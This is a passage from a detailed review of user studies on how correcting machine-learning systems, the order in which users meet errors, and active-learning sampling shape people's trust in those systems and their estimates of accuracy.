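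The results for people who only corrected the classifier's answers also raise doubts about the hypothesis. Every passage clearly belonged to one subject or the other, so correcting an answer was as objective as correcting a box. If correcting clear mistakes lowers people's opinion of a system, this group should have thought less of the classifier than the quality-control group did, but there was no significant evidence of this. However, there were only two possible answers, so anyone who judged an answer wrong already knew the right one. Correcting it took almost no extra work, unlike redrawing a box.

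The amount of work suggests an explanation that doesn't involve subjectivity. Participants redrew boxes only where the face detector had made errors, but they could edit the word list for any passage, including those the classifier had got right. Someone who edited all 15 lists in a round would spend extra effort on 12 successes as well as three errors, so the errors wouldn't stand out. Participants averaged at most about seven seconds on each photograph, so drawing a box would have made an error noticeably slower to deal with than a success. Reading would make this difference smaller for passages, which took about 25 to 30 seconds each whether the classifier was right or wrong. Error salience would therefore predict a clear effect with faces and little or none with words, even if every passage had a single correct list of words.

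People's general attitude to subjective tasks doesn't settle the matter either. Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. This finding and Honeycutt and colleagues' hypothesis could both be true, because the finding concerns how much people trust a system to begin with, and the hypothesis concerns how correcting the system changes that trust.

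### Separating the causes

An experimenter could test the hypothesis by showing everyone the same passages, answers and highlighted words, and changing only how subjective the corrections seem. The experimenter would tell half of the participants that experts had agreed on the five right words for each passage, and tell the other half that there was no right list and they should choose the words they found most telling. Within each half, some people would edit the lists and others would only judge the answers. If Honeycutt and colleagues are right, editing should lower estimates of accuracy among people told there was a right list, and lower them less or not at all among the others.

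Castelo and colleagues showed that wording can change how objective a task seems, and that people trust an algorithm more when its task seems more objective. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, a summary of their work, describes a test of two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. People were more likely to click on the one that presented objective, quantifiable data as the best way to choose whom to date. Because such wording can change trust by itself, the experimenter would need a group under each description of the task that judges the answers without editing them. The experimenter would then compare the effect of editing under the two descriptions.

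Another version could test whether the extra work is responsible. Some participants would edit the words only when the classifier got the subject wrong, and others only when it got the subject right. If the work matters, the first group should give lower estimates, even if the choice of words seems subjective. The experimenter could also test whether explanations matter by hiding the five words from some of the people who correct the answers.

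*Comparison of Text-Based Inputs* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) shows how to vary the work of giving feedback within a single task. Participants watched short videos and checked descriptions that an AI model had written. Depending on their group, they answered yes or no, selected the wrong words, replaced the wrong words, or wrote freely. The researchers aimed to compare the time people took and the quality of their feedback. If they had also asked participants to estimate the model's accuracy after each block of videos, they could have tested whether more laborious corrections lower that estimate.

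To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the 2020 study, an experiment would need about 85 people in each of two groups, or 170 in all. Showing that a different description of the task removes the effect would take at least twice as many people per group, according to the statistics blog Data Colada. That experiment would also need four groups, bringing the total to about 680 people.

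If the description only halved the effect, the experimenter would need about 2,700 people. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, so an interaction half as large as the main effect needs a sample 16 times as big. The three experiments in the 2026 paper had 345 participants in total, including the 50 or so from 2020.

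## Sorting emails: when trust rises and perceived accuracy falls

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), found that people who gave feedback to an email-sorting program trusted it more than people who gave none. In contrast, people who corrected the face detector trusted it less, and people who edited the textbook classifier's words trusted it about as much as everyone else did. The researchers also reported that one kind of feedback made the email program seem less accurate, though their evidence for this is contradictory.

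### The inbox task

Participants imagined that they had to sort their boss's inbox and were deciding whether a classifier would help. Each person read 20 emails, which the classifier had labelled as being about hockey or baseball. (The researchers borrowed the task from earlier work, including a study of EluciDebug, a classifier whose reasons users can edit.)

Some participants gave no feedback. Others gave instance-level feedback by telling the classifier which sport each email was about, even when its label was already correct. The rest gave feature-level feedback by naming the three words they thought most useful for classifying each email and the sport those words pointed to. Half of each group also saw an explanation, which highlighted the three words that most influenced the classifier. This made six groups of about 30 people each.

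The researchers ran the experiment twice, with the same 20 emails but different classifiers. The weaker classifier, trained on 16 emails, correctly labelled 15 of the 20 and 76.5% of a larger test set. The stronger one, trained on 200 emails, correctly labelled 18 and 94.4% of the test set. The analysis covers 178 people for the weaker classifier and 180 for the stronger one.

Everyone, including the people who gave no feedback, also told the researchers which sport each email was about. With the weaker classifier, 91% of these answers were right and 1% were wrong (the rest were "not sure"), so most people must have been able to spot most of the classifier's errors. The main difference between people who gave instance-level feedback and those who gave none was that the first group also told the classifier the answer.

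The classifier never used this feedback during the session. With every email, the researchers reminded people that it would learn from their feedback only after they had finished all 20. People then rated it without seeing any further output. In the face experiments, by contrast, people who corrected the system kept seeing errors after each supposed update.

### More trust in a weak classifier

Participants rated their agreement with a series of statements on a seven-point scale. The table shows how many agreed at least slightly, with and without explanations combined:

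| Weaker classifier | No feedback | Instance-level | Feature-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would be frustrated using it | 62% | 44% | 36% |
| Would trust it | 43% | 56% | 61% |
| It can tell the two sports apart | 80% | 95% | 85% |

Feedback lowered frustration (F(2,172) = 7.92) and raised trust (F(2,172) = 4.27, p = 0.015). On both measures, each kind of feedback differed significantly from no feedback. Feedback accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. Correcting the system accounted for about as much in the 2020 face experiment, but there it lowered trust.

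One possible reason for the difference is that the researchers in the email experiment promised that the classifier would learn, and people rated it before they could see whether it had. Another is that correcting an email took no more work than confirming one, whereas correcting errors in the other experiment meant redrawing boxes. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which reason matters more. An experimenter could find out by having half of the participants review another 20 emails after the supposed update, then asking everyone about trust. If the first reason is right, the extra trust should shrink among people who see that the classifier still makes as many errors.

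### Contradictory evidence on accuracy

Smith-Renner and colleagues report that feedback affected perceived accuracy (F(2,172) = 4.72, p = 0.010), and that people who gave feature-level feedback thought the weaker classifier was less accurate than people who gave no feedback did. But a few paragraphs earlier, they write that feedback made people think the classifier was more accurate. The lead researcher's dissertation, *Designing for the Human in the Loop* (Renner, 2020), repeats that sentence.

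The answers in the table don't show a drop either. Of the people who gave feature-level feedback, 85% agreed that the classifier could tell the sports apart, compared with 80% of those who gave none. The drop could still be real, because the statistical test takes into account how strongly people agreed. If most people who gave feature-level feedback agreed only slightly and most of the others agreed strongly, the first group could have a lower average even though more of its members agreed. The researchers may also have misreported the direction of the effect. Each group's average rating would show whether there was a drop, but the paper gives only the overall average, 5.2 out of 7.

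I would therefore treat the rise in trust as reasonably well supported and the fall in perceived accuracy as doubtful.

If the drop is real, error salience is not an obvious cause, because people named three words for every email and so spent as much effort on the classifier's successes as on its errors. Choosing words may instead have made them doubt the classifier's reasoning, since about 77% of their choices were not among its top three. But half of these people never saw the classifier's words, and the researchers found no significant evidence that explanations changed the effect of feedback on perceived accuracy.

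### Trusting a system that is about to improve

Trust could rise while perceived accuracy falls because the two statements refer to the classifier at different times. "The model is able to distinguish between hockey and baseball emails" is about the classifier as it is now, while "I would trust this model to correctly categorize my boss's emails" is about future use, after the classifier has supposedly learned from the feedback.

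Suppose one person has named 60 useful words. She thinks the classifier is right 72% of the time now and expects 85% once it has learned. Another person has given no feedback, thinks the classifier is right 76% of the time, and expects no change. The first person thinks less of the classifier's current accuracy but has more reason to trust it with next week's emails. (These numbers are invented.)

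People's expectations partly fit this explanation. With the weaker classifier, 76% of those who gave feature-level feedback expected it to do better on another set of emails, compared with 47% of those who gave none. But instance-level feedback also raised trust, without significantly raising expectations. With the stronger classifier, feature-level feedback raised expectations even more but didn't raise trust. So expecting improvement can't be the whole explanation. People may also trust a system more simply because it takes their input, as the voice effect would predict.

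The researchers asked every participant about both trust and expected improvement, so they could check whether those who expected the most improvement also trusted the classifier most. A future experiment could measure trust in the current classifier separately from trust in it after an update.

### What explanations reveal about good and bad classifiers

Explanations affected trust in the weaker classifier more than feedback did. The table shows how many people in each group said they would trust each classifier:

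| Would trust it | Weaker, no explanation | Weaker, explanation | Stronger, no explanation | Stronger, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 57% | 30% | 90% | 73% |
| Instance-level | 73% | 38% | 70% | 77% |
| Feature-level | 77% | 45% | 63% | 83% |

With the weaker classifier, explanations lowered trust (F(1,172) = 14.57) and raised frustration (F(1,172) = 20.05). The share of frustrated people rose by 23 percentage points among those who gave no feedback, 35 points among those who gave instance-level feedback, and 25 points among those who gave feature-level feedback. The researchers had expected explanations to frustrate mainly people who could see the classifier's flaws but not fix them. Being able to correct the classifier did make people less frustrated overall.

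Participants' comments suggest why. People who saw explanations often complained about the highlighted words, while those who saw none more often complained about the number of mistakes. The researchers report that 81% of people with explanations thought the classifier was not good enough, compared with 26% of those without. These figures average about 53%, but the reported overall share is 40%, so the researchers may have counted several kinds of complaint together.

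Explanations had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the weaker classifier was (F(1,172) = 1.59). People can reasonably trust a classifier less without thinking it has made more errors. If it labels an email correctly because of an irrelevant word, it may get the next one wrong.

Some of the blame may belong to the explanations, however. The researchers highlighted the words with the largest value of:

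|p(word given baseball) − p(word given hockey)|

Here p is the classifier's estimate of how often a word appears in emails about each sport. A Naive Bayes classifier weighs words by the ratio of the two probabilities, not by this difference. Suppose "the" makes up 5.0% of the words in baseball emails and 4.4% in hockey emails, while "puck" makes up 0.01% and 0.30%. The difference is larger for "the" (0.6 points against 0.29), so the formula would highlight "the" first. But "puck" is 30 times as common in hockey emails as in baseball emails, while "the" is only about 1.1 times as common in baseball emails as in hockey emails. With eight training emails per sport, the frequencies of common words would often differ widely between the sports by chance. Smith-Renner and colleagues acknowledge that their method could highlight words that are likely in both kinds of email, especially with the weaker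 classifier. People may therefore have thought its reasoning was worse than it was.

The stronger classifier's explanations made a better impression. About 46% of the words that people chose as feedback were also among the classifier's top three words, twice the share for the weaker classifier. According to the researchers, 80% of the people who saw explanations thought the stronger classifier was good enough, compared with 65% of those who didn't. Explanations seem to help people see whether a classifier has many faults or mostly reasons well. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two experiments, and they didn't directly test whether the effect of explanations depended on the classifier's quality.

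With the stronger classifier, neither feedback nor explanations had a significant effect on perceived accuracy. But at least 93% of every group agreed that this classifier could tell the sports apart, which left little room for differences, so the result isn't strong evidence that feedback is harmless.

The effect of feedback on trust in the stronger classifier depended on whether people saw explanations (F(2,174) = 5.69, p = 0.004). In the only significant comparison between groups, people who gave feature-level feedback without seeing an explanation trusted the classifier less than people who gave no feedback and saw no explanation (63% against 90%). The researchers suggest that people may dislike giving detailed feedback when they don't understand why the classifier needs it or how best to help. A request for help may also make a good classifier seem worse than it is.

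They recommend that designers never ask for detailed feedback without showing an explanation. The experiment only partly supports this. Among people who gave feature-level feedback, 83% of those who saw explanations said they would trust the classifier, against 63% of those who didn't. That difference, six people out of 30, was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Expecting a classifier to correct itself

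After rating the weaker classifier, participants saw four emails and predicted how it would label them. It had already labelled one of them wrongly. Of the people who had given feedback, 82% thought it would now get that email right, compared with 53% of those who had given none.

The first group's answer was reasonable, because the researchers had told them that the classifier would learn. The second group would have been wrong to expect learning, because nothing had happened that could change the classifier. But some of them may have forgotten that it had got this email wrong. Someone who had forgotten could reasonably predict that the classifier would label the email correctly, because it was right three times out of four.

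Other answers give clearer evidence of a misconception. Of the 60 people who gave no feedback, 47% expected the weaker classifier to do better on new emails, and 28% explained that it would learn from its mistakes. Only 13% said it had nothing to learn from. One participant in the second experiment wrote that such systems "just get better at what they do the more they do them". Some people may also have thought the classifier could use the labels they had given to the researchers.

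The researchers suspected that explanations would encourage this misconception, because a person who can explain a mistake can usually learn from it. They found no significant effect. Among people who gave no feedback, those who saw explanations were less likely to expect the old error to disappear (43% against 63%), but groups of 30 are too small to support a firm conclusion.

Expecting a classifier to improve without new training is a different error from misjudging its current accuracy. A user might correctly estimate that a classifier is right 75% of the time, but expect it to reach 85% next month. If it stays at 75%, she will then overestimate its accuracy by 10 points, and may stop checking its output too early. An experimenter who asks only about current accuracy would miss this error.

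After the experiments, the researchers calculated how much the feedback would have helped. For instance-level feedback, they added each person's 20 labelled emails to the training data. For feature-level feedback, they raised the weight of each chosen word by 20% for the sport the person had named and lowered it by 20% for the other. The table compares the results with people's expectations, which Renner charts for each group:

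| | Expected the weaker classifier to improve | Its accuracy with feedback | Expected the stronger classifier to improve | Its accuracy with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 47% | 76.5% (unchanged) | 52% | 94.4% (unchanged) |
| Instance-level | 59% | 83.6% | 52% | 95.1% |
| Feature-level | 76% | 86.2% | 90% | 95.8% |

People who gave feature-level feedback were right to expect improvement, but more of them expected it from the stronger classifier than from the weaker one. Their feedback would have raised the stronger classifier's accuracy by only 1.4 points and the weaker one's by 9.7. People who gave instance-level feedback were more sceptical. In the second experiment, 17 of them called their feedback inadequate, and some wanted to tell the classifier why it was wrong.

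### Later work on systems that people teach

In *Teachable Conversational Agents for Crowdwork*, Chhibber, Goh and Law (2022) tested whether teaching a system makes people more willing to rely on it. Half of their 80 participants taught a chatbot called Kai to sort news articles into four categories. The others worked with a version that the researchers said other trustworthy workers had already trained. Participants could then label 12 more articles themselves or hand some over to Kai, and earned 17 cents for each correct label.

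The people who had taught Kai trusted it more, by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.02), which is about half the typical spread of scores. They also handed over more articles, and 11 of the 40 teachers gave Kai all 12, compared with four of the 40 people in the other group. But the evidence on reliance is weaker than it looks, because 25 teachers handed over at least one article, compared with 19 people in the other group, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

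Kai's learning was simulated. Its accuracy rose with the number of articles covered, regardless of how well people taught it, and ended at the same level as the pre-trained version's. Some participants handed over articles because they believed they had taught Kai well, and so misjudged why it had improved.

Teaching may not be what raised their trust, however, because only the teachers saw Kai improve. The other group's version had the same accuracy throughout. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in research on how people judge whether an agent is learning. When people watch an agent while teaching it, it is hard to separate what they observe from what they expect. A third group that watched Kai improve without teaching it would have helped separate the effect of teaching from that of seeing improvement. It is also unclear whether the teachers were right to rely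 on Kai more. Both versions ended up equally accurate, so the extra reliance may have avoided under-trust or been over-trust, depending on whether the teachers or Kai would have labelled the articles better.

Experience with machine learning doesn't necessarily prevent misconceptions about it. *Wizard of Errors* (2023) reports that when people who had trained models played the part of one, they gave higher confidence scores to correct answers than to wrong ones, as if a model could detect its own mistakes. A real model can give equally high scores to wrong answers.

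Chatbots make it even harder for users to know what their corrections will change. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about how chatbots remember things. Some thought a chatbot forgot everything when a conversation ended, while others thought their conversations were used to train the model. Several, including an AI researcher, admitted they didn't know.

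Each of these beliefs can be partly right. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the model doesn't learn from a user in real time, but developers may use conversations to train a new version weeks or months later. Some chatbots also save notes between conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's saved memories, found that on average 84% of them directly repeated some of the user's words. After one person asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved a note that the user liked Nirvana. A user who sees that a chatbot has remembered a correction could easily conclude that the model has learned, when the chatbot has only saved a note.

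Users can also make the opposite mistake of failing to notice that a system has changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes how updates can disrupt users' mental models, so that users and the system perform worse together until the users adjust. If users can't tell how the system's reasoning has changed, they may take longer to adjust, even when the new version is more accurate.

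## Meeting errors early or late: two studies that disagree

Two people can use the same photo program and encounter its errors at different times. A woman might start with a wedding album, where the faces are sharp and the program gets nearly every name right, and end with her grandmother's faded prints. Her brother might start with the prints and spend his first half hour fixing names. By the end, both have seen the same successes and errors, but if early experience counts for more, he will think less of the program than she does.

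The designer can do little about when users meet errors, because users choose which album to open. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, make this point about open-ended tools, and tested how meeting a tool's weaknesses first affects people. They found a primacy effect, in which early information counts for more than later information. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, looked for order effects among people who were correcting a model, and found very little.

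### Checking kitchen rules with a search tool

In the 2021 experiment, 110 students used a search tool and 30 videos of people cooking to check whether a restaurant's staff were following the kitchen rules. They chose an action, an object and a place from menus, and the tool sorted the videos by whether it had detected that activity. They could open any video to check, but they couldn't correct the tool. The tool's errors came from a real model.

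The model was consistently good at recognising some things, such as carrots, and bad at others, such as pineapples. The researchers wrote four rules that depended on its strengths and four that depended on its weaknesses. One of the weakness rules allowed staff to use pineapples on no more than three days a week. About half of the students got the strength rules first, and the others got the weakness rules first. Half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the parts of the video that the model had relied on, the activities it thought most likely, and how confident it was.

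Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first gave fewer wrong answers about the rules (F(1,106) = 6.55). They also gave lower estimates of how accurately the tool detected the things it was good at (F = 6.24). Each difference was about half a standard deviation. Explanations had no significant effect on either measure.

With the face detector, it was unclear whether correctors or checkers judged its accuracy better. In this study, the lower estimates were probably less accurate, because the tool was so reliable at what it did well that users could hardly overestimate it.

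Order made no significant difference to the estimates for the things the tool was bad at. The researchers suspect that students overlooked many of the errors. Students only had to open a few matches to catch a video that the tool had wrongly listed as a match, but they had to search a much longer list of non-matches to catch one that it had missed.

The scoring may also have hidden some understanding. The researchers defined the tool's accuracy for each item as the share of its matches that were right. If pineapples appear in eight videos and the tool finds three of them, with no false matches, it is 100% accurate by this definition. A student who noticed the five missing videos and answered 40% would be scored as 60 points too low.

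### Confidence without understanding

The students also predicted, for each of 12 still pictures, whether the tool would count it as a match for a given search. Those who had seen explanations were right 59.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for those who had not. Order made no significant difference either.

The students averaged 60%, or about seven right answers, while guessing would give 50%, or six. Nourani and colleagues describe the scores as around 50% in their discussion, but with 110 students an average of 60% is clearly better than chance. It doesn't necessarily show that the students understood the tool's faults, because a student who assumes the tool is always right and answers with what she sees in the picture will predict correctly whenever the tool is correct.

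Explanations made students more confident in these predictions (F = 4.12) but did not make the predictions more accurate. The difference came from students who met the weaknesses first and saw no explanations. They were less confident than each of the other three groups, and no other difference was significant. Either meeting the strengths first or seeing explanations was apparently enough to raise students' confidence without improving their predictions.

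The researchers call this overconfidence. But students could only mark their confidence in each prediction as low or high, so we can't compare it directly with the 60% they got right. It would help to know whether they were right more often when they marked high confidence. If they weren't, they couldn't have used their confidence to judge which predictions to believe.

### A worse picture and better answers

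The students with the less accurate picture of the tool's strengths did better at the task. This seems odd, since the usual reason to give users an accurate picture is to help them decide when to rely on a system.

The two kinds of mistake had different consequences in this task. A student who wrongly doubted the tool's ability to find carrots and opened every carrot video to check would waste a few minutes but still get the rule right. If she wrongly trusted its ability to find pineapples, she would skip the checking and get the rule wrong. The researchers counted wrong answers, so only over-trust lowered students' scores. With a tight deadline, the doubters might have done worse.

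Nourani and colleagues also think that the students who met the strengths first relied on the tool too much, while the others relied more on themselves. Their evidence for this is indirect. Students who met the weaknesses first reported using the explanations less (F(1,156) = 4.76). But only 54 students saw explanations, and each rated three kinds. The researchers analyzed these 162 ratings as if they came from 162 different people, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Students who relied more on themselves might also have taken longer or made more searches, but the researchers found no significant difference in either. The number of videos students opened would be a more direct measure, but the paper doesn't report it.

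Tiredness is another possible cause. The weakness rules were probably harder to check, and students who got them first were still fresh when they did so. The wrong answers could help show whether students were tired or relied on the tool too much. If they relied on it too much, their wrong answers should match what its lists of videos suggested. Tired students would also make mistakes that the lists didn't suggest.

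The researchers suggest that designers give users a guided introduction that mostly shows the system's strengths but includes an occasional error and explains why it happened. They hope this would give users an accurate picture without making them careless, but they didn't test it. Where a wrong answer would be much worse than spending a few minutes checking, their results support showing the weaknesses early more than they support this approach.

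### Who forms a first impression

An early error can lower someone's opinion of a system only if she recognises it as an error. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 111 people 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, with names that a classifier had supposedly chosen. Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong. Some people saw all the right names first, and others saw all the wrong ones first.

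Among people who had studied entomology for at least a year, those who saw the classifier's wrong names first gave lower final estimates of its accuracy. Novices overestimated its accuracy in both orders, probably because they couldn't spot most of its errors.

The researchers also asked about trust after every five photographs. Among the experienced people, average trust was much higher when the right names came first, but this difference alone doesn't show bias. An unbiased person, whose trust exactly matched the share of names that had been right so far, would average 80% when the right names came first and 17% when the wrong names did. The changes over time are a better test. The unbiased person's trust would fall from 100% to 47.5% in the first order and rise from 0% to 47.5% in the second. The experienced people's trust did fall when the right names came first, but it rose only slightly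 when the wrong names did. One of them noticed the improvement but said the earlier mistakes had been "too scandalous".

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) report the kitchen experiment again in a later paper, *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, and relate it to other work on how past experience affects people's use of AI. They describe a three-session, six-day study by Tolmeijer and others in which first impressions carried over from one session to the next, especially when the system was often wrong. They also suggest that people who have to correct errors from the start may become anchored to a poor opinion of a system. If so, the order in which users meet errors should matter a great deal in interactive machine learning.

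### Correcting boxes on blurred faces

Pesenti and colleagues tested this with a harder version of the face task that Honeycutt and colleagues used. Each photograph contained one heavily blurred face and a box showing where a simulated model had supposedly found it. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Wrong boxes either missed the face completely or covered a quarter of it.

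In their first experiment, 359 people each reviewed 40 photographs, and the box was right in 24 of them. For a third of the participants, accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another third it fell from 80% to 40%, and for the rest it stayed at 60%.

Afterwards, people rated four statements about the model from one to seven: it works well, is predictable, is reliable, and can do the task better than a novice. The average ratings were 3.06 when accuracy rose, 3.11 when it stayed the same and 3.13 when it fell (p = 0.909). With about 120 people in each group, the true difference between meeting most errors early and meeting most late is unlikely to be more than a third of a point. If order had affected these ratings as strongly as it affected estimates of the search tool's strengths, the experiment would have had about a 90% chance of detecting it.

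The order of errors did have a small effect on behaviour. The researchers measured agreement as the share of the model's box that a participant's final box still covered. On the eight photographs out of 40 where the box was wrong and the face was hard to find, agreement averaged 19% among people who met most of the errors early, and 24% in each of the other groups. Even someone who placed every box perfectly would score 12.5% on these photographs, because half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face. People therefore rarely relied much on the wrong boxes.

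This could be a primacy effect, as the researchers suggest, with early errors teaching people to doubt the model when they were unsure. Tiredness could also have contributed, because people who met most errors early saw six of those eight photographs in the first half, when they were fresher. But if tiredness were the whole explanation, the group with constant accuracy should have fallen between the other two, and it didn't.

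The second experiment, with 354 new people, avoided the problem by having everyone finish with the same photographs. In an initial session of 40 photographs, the model was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. After a five-second pause, in which the model supposedly learned from users' feedback, every group saw the same final set of 40 photographs, and the model was right on 60% of them. Agreement in this final session was 63% in the group that started at 40% accuracy, 62% in the 60% group and 61% in the 80% group. Ratings didn't differ significantly either (3.38, 3.43 and 3.34, p = 0.821).

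Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has been updated. Testing this would require another group that took the same pause but heard nothing about an update. It would also help to know how participants rated the model after the initial session, when its accuracy did differ between groups. Participants filled in the questionnaire then too, but the paper gives only one set of ratings for this experiment. If they rated a model that was right 80% of the time no higher than one that was right 40% of the time, the questionnaire's four statements would not be sensitive enough to detect an order effect.

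The quality of people's corrections hardly depended on order. On average, their final boxes covered 75% or 76% of the face in each group of the first experiment and 78% in each group of the second, which the researchers consider generally satisfactory. But when the face was hard to find and the box was already right, people's final boxes in the first experiment covered only 67% of the face, so they often moved correct boxes out of place. A real model would have learned some new errors from these corrections. The instructions may have encouraged the unnecessary moves, because Pesenti and colleagues told participants to move a box if they could improve its position "even slightly".

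### Why the results might differ

| | Kitchen rules | Blurred faces |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 110 students | 713 people recruited online |
| Who chose the outputs to check | Participants | Researchers |
| Could participants correct outputs? | No | Yes, all of them |
| How opinions were measured | Estimated accuracy for particular things, such as carrots | Four ratings of the whole model |
| How behaviour was measured | Wrong answers about the rules | Agreement with the boxes and quality of corrections |
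| Opinions of people who met errors early | Lower estimates for the tool's strengths | No significant difference |
| Behaviour of people who met errors early | Fewer wrong answers | Slightly less agreement with some wrong boxes, in one experiment |

The experiments' results differ more on people's opinions than on their behaviour. In the kitchen experiment and the first face experiment, people who saw errors early seem to have been a little less likely to follow wrong outputs.

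The two studies may disagree about opinions partly because their questions differed. A student who starts with pineapples might underrate the tool's ability to find carrots but still have a fair idea of how good it is overall. The students did estimate the tool's overall accuracy, which would be the closest match to the ratings in the face experiments, but the paper doesn't report those estimates.

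Another possible reason is that the students chose what to look at. Someone who has given up on a search tool may stop testing it and never discover that it handles carrots well. In the face experiments, the next photograph appeared regardless of what participants thought of the model, so they all saw its later successes. However, the students who met the weaknesses first did not make fewer searches, which makes this explanation less convincing.

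The errors may also have been less striking in the face experiments. Accuracy changed between 40% and 80%, whereas the entomologists saw a long run of correct names and a long run of wrong ones. The blur made some errors hard to recognise, and the novices in the insect experiment showed that order matters little to people who can't see the errors. But half the faces were fairly easy to find, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

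Two studies disagree about whether early or late errors matter more. *When Algorithms Err* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2023) found that an early error made people rely less on an algorithm, while a late one had only a temporary effect. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) found a recency effect, with later errors lowering trust more. In that study, 364 people each saw 14 images, with at most one error by the classifier. Trust was lowest when a severe error came last, at 2.72 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last.

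Both findings could be right, because the researchers measured different things. Freel and colleagues asked about trust straight after the last image, when a late error was still fresh. Trust might have recovered if people had kept using the classifier. The evidence for the recency effect is also fairly weak. When the researchers left out the people who saw no errors, the effect of timing was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the evidence that timing mattered more for severe errors was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

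### The order of errors and the effect of correcting them

Everyone in the experiments by Pesenti and colleagues could correct the model, and no comparison group only looked at the boxes or marked them right or wrong. The experiments therefore test whether the timing of errors matters, but not whether correcting them changes people's opinion of the model. The average rating of about three out of seven might have been higher, lower or the same if people had only checked the boxes.

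The lack of an order effect also says little about error salience. In the formula used earlier for the face detector, w is the weight of an error relative to a success. For the first blurred-face experiment, it gives:

perceived accuracy = 24 / (24 + 16w)

If w is 1.5, the estimate is 50% instead of 60%, whether the 16 errors come early or late. Correcting could therefore lower everyone's opinion of the model by the same amount, and comparing the two orders would not reveal it.

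An experimenter could study both questions together by repeating the blurred-face task with a second set of participants who only mark each box as right or wrong. The 2020 face experiment varied both correction and the order of errors, but its groups were small.

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, did include a group that made no corrections. They asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI system that highlighted the words it had relied on. Between two batches of 10 reviews, most participants worked through eight more, correcting the highlights and marking the advice as right or wrong. These participants saw the system's weaknesses first, its strengths first or a random mixture, depending on their group. The remaining 57 judged the same eight reviews in the same way as the two batches.

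The researchers had hoped that correcting the system would help people judge when to rely on it, but they found no significant improvement, and no significant differences in reliance between the four groups. People who saw the system's weaknesses first showed the clearest signs of change. Their agreement with the system fell from 71% to 66%. When they had initially disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 29% of the time, down from 39%. The system was right about 80% of the reviews in each batch, more often than the participants were, so relying on it less was likely to hurt them. This group's accuracy fell from 68% to 63%.

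Even if this drop is real, correcting the highlights may not have caused it. After each of the eight reviews, He and colleagues told the people making corrections whether the advice had been right, and it was right only half the time. The comparison group saw the same advice but never learned how often it was wrong.

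## When the system chooses which outputs users check

In the hotel-review experiment, the researchers chose the eight reviews that users corrected, and anyone who judged the system by those eight would have thought it much worse than it was. In active learning, the model's uncertainty determines which outputs people check, so they can see a similarly unrepresentative sample in ordinary use.

### How a model picks its questions

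Suppose the photo program has 10,000 pictures without names, and each shows one of the two cousins. Active learning could go as follows.

1. For each picture, the program calculates the probability p that it shows the first cousin.
2. It turns each probability into an uncertainty score. A common one is entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when the program is certain and 1 when the two names are equally likely. A probability of 99% gives a score of 0.08, 80% gives 0.72, and 52% gives almost 1.
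3. It shows the user the picture with the highest score, often with the name it would have chosen.
4. The user confirms or corrects the name, and the program learns from the answer before choosing again.

The program asks users to check a picture it labeled with 52% confidence before one it labeled with 99% confidence, because it can already predict the answer for the second. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) describes this approach, called uncertainty sampling, as the most common way to choose what users check. Other methods also consider how typical a picture is of the whole collection, so that users don't waste time on unusual ones.

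### An estimate that is 30 points too low

Suppose the program names 95% of all the pictures correctly and sends the user the 1,000 it is least sure of. It names only 65% of those correctly.

| | Pictures | Named correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent for review | 1,000 | 650 | 65% |
| Not sent | 9,000 | 8,850 | 98% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

If a user checks every picture she receives, remembers them all perfectly and assumes the rest are similar, she will estimate the program's accuracy at 65%. Her signed estimation error is 65 − 95 = −30 percentage points.

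The same problem affects researchers who measure a model's error rate on items it selected. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show that the average error on such items is generally a biased estimate of the average error on all items. *Depth Uncertainty Networks for Active Learning* (2021) explains that the measured error is usually too high because active learning favours items that are difficult to predict.

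Error salience would also lower the user's estimate, by making her give too much weight to the errors she saw. In this example she weighs the errors correctly, and her estimate is low because the pictures she saw were not a fair sample. For error salience alone to bring her estimate down from 95% to 65% on a fair sample, she would have to give each error about ten times the weight of a success. The two effects can also combine. If she gives each error in the queue one and a half times the weight of a success, her estimate falls to 55%.

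An experimenter could separate the effect of a misleading sample from that of error salience by asking the user how often the program was right about the pictures she saw, and how often it is right about the whole collection. If only the sample misleads her, she will answer 65% to both. Error salience would make her first answer too low as well.

The size of the sampling error depends on how selective the program is:

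error = −(share of items not shown) × (accuracy on items not shown − accuracy on items shown)

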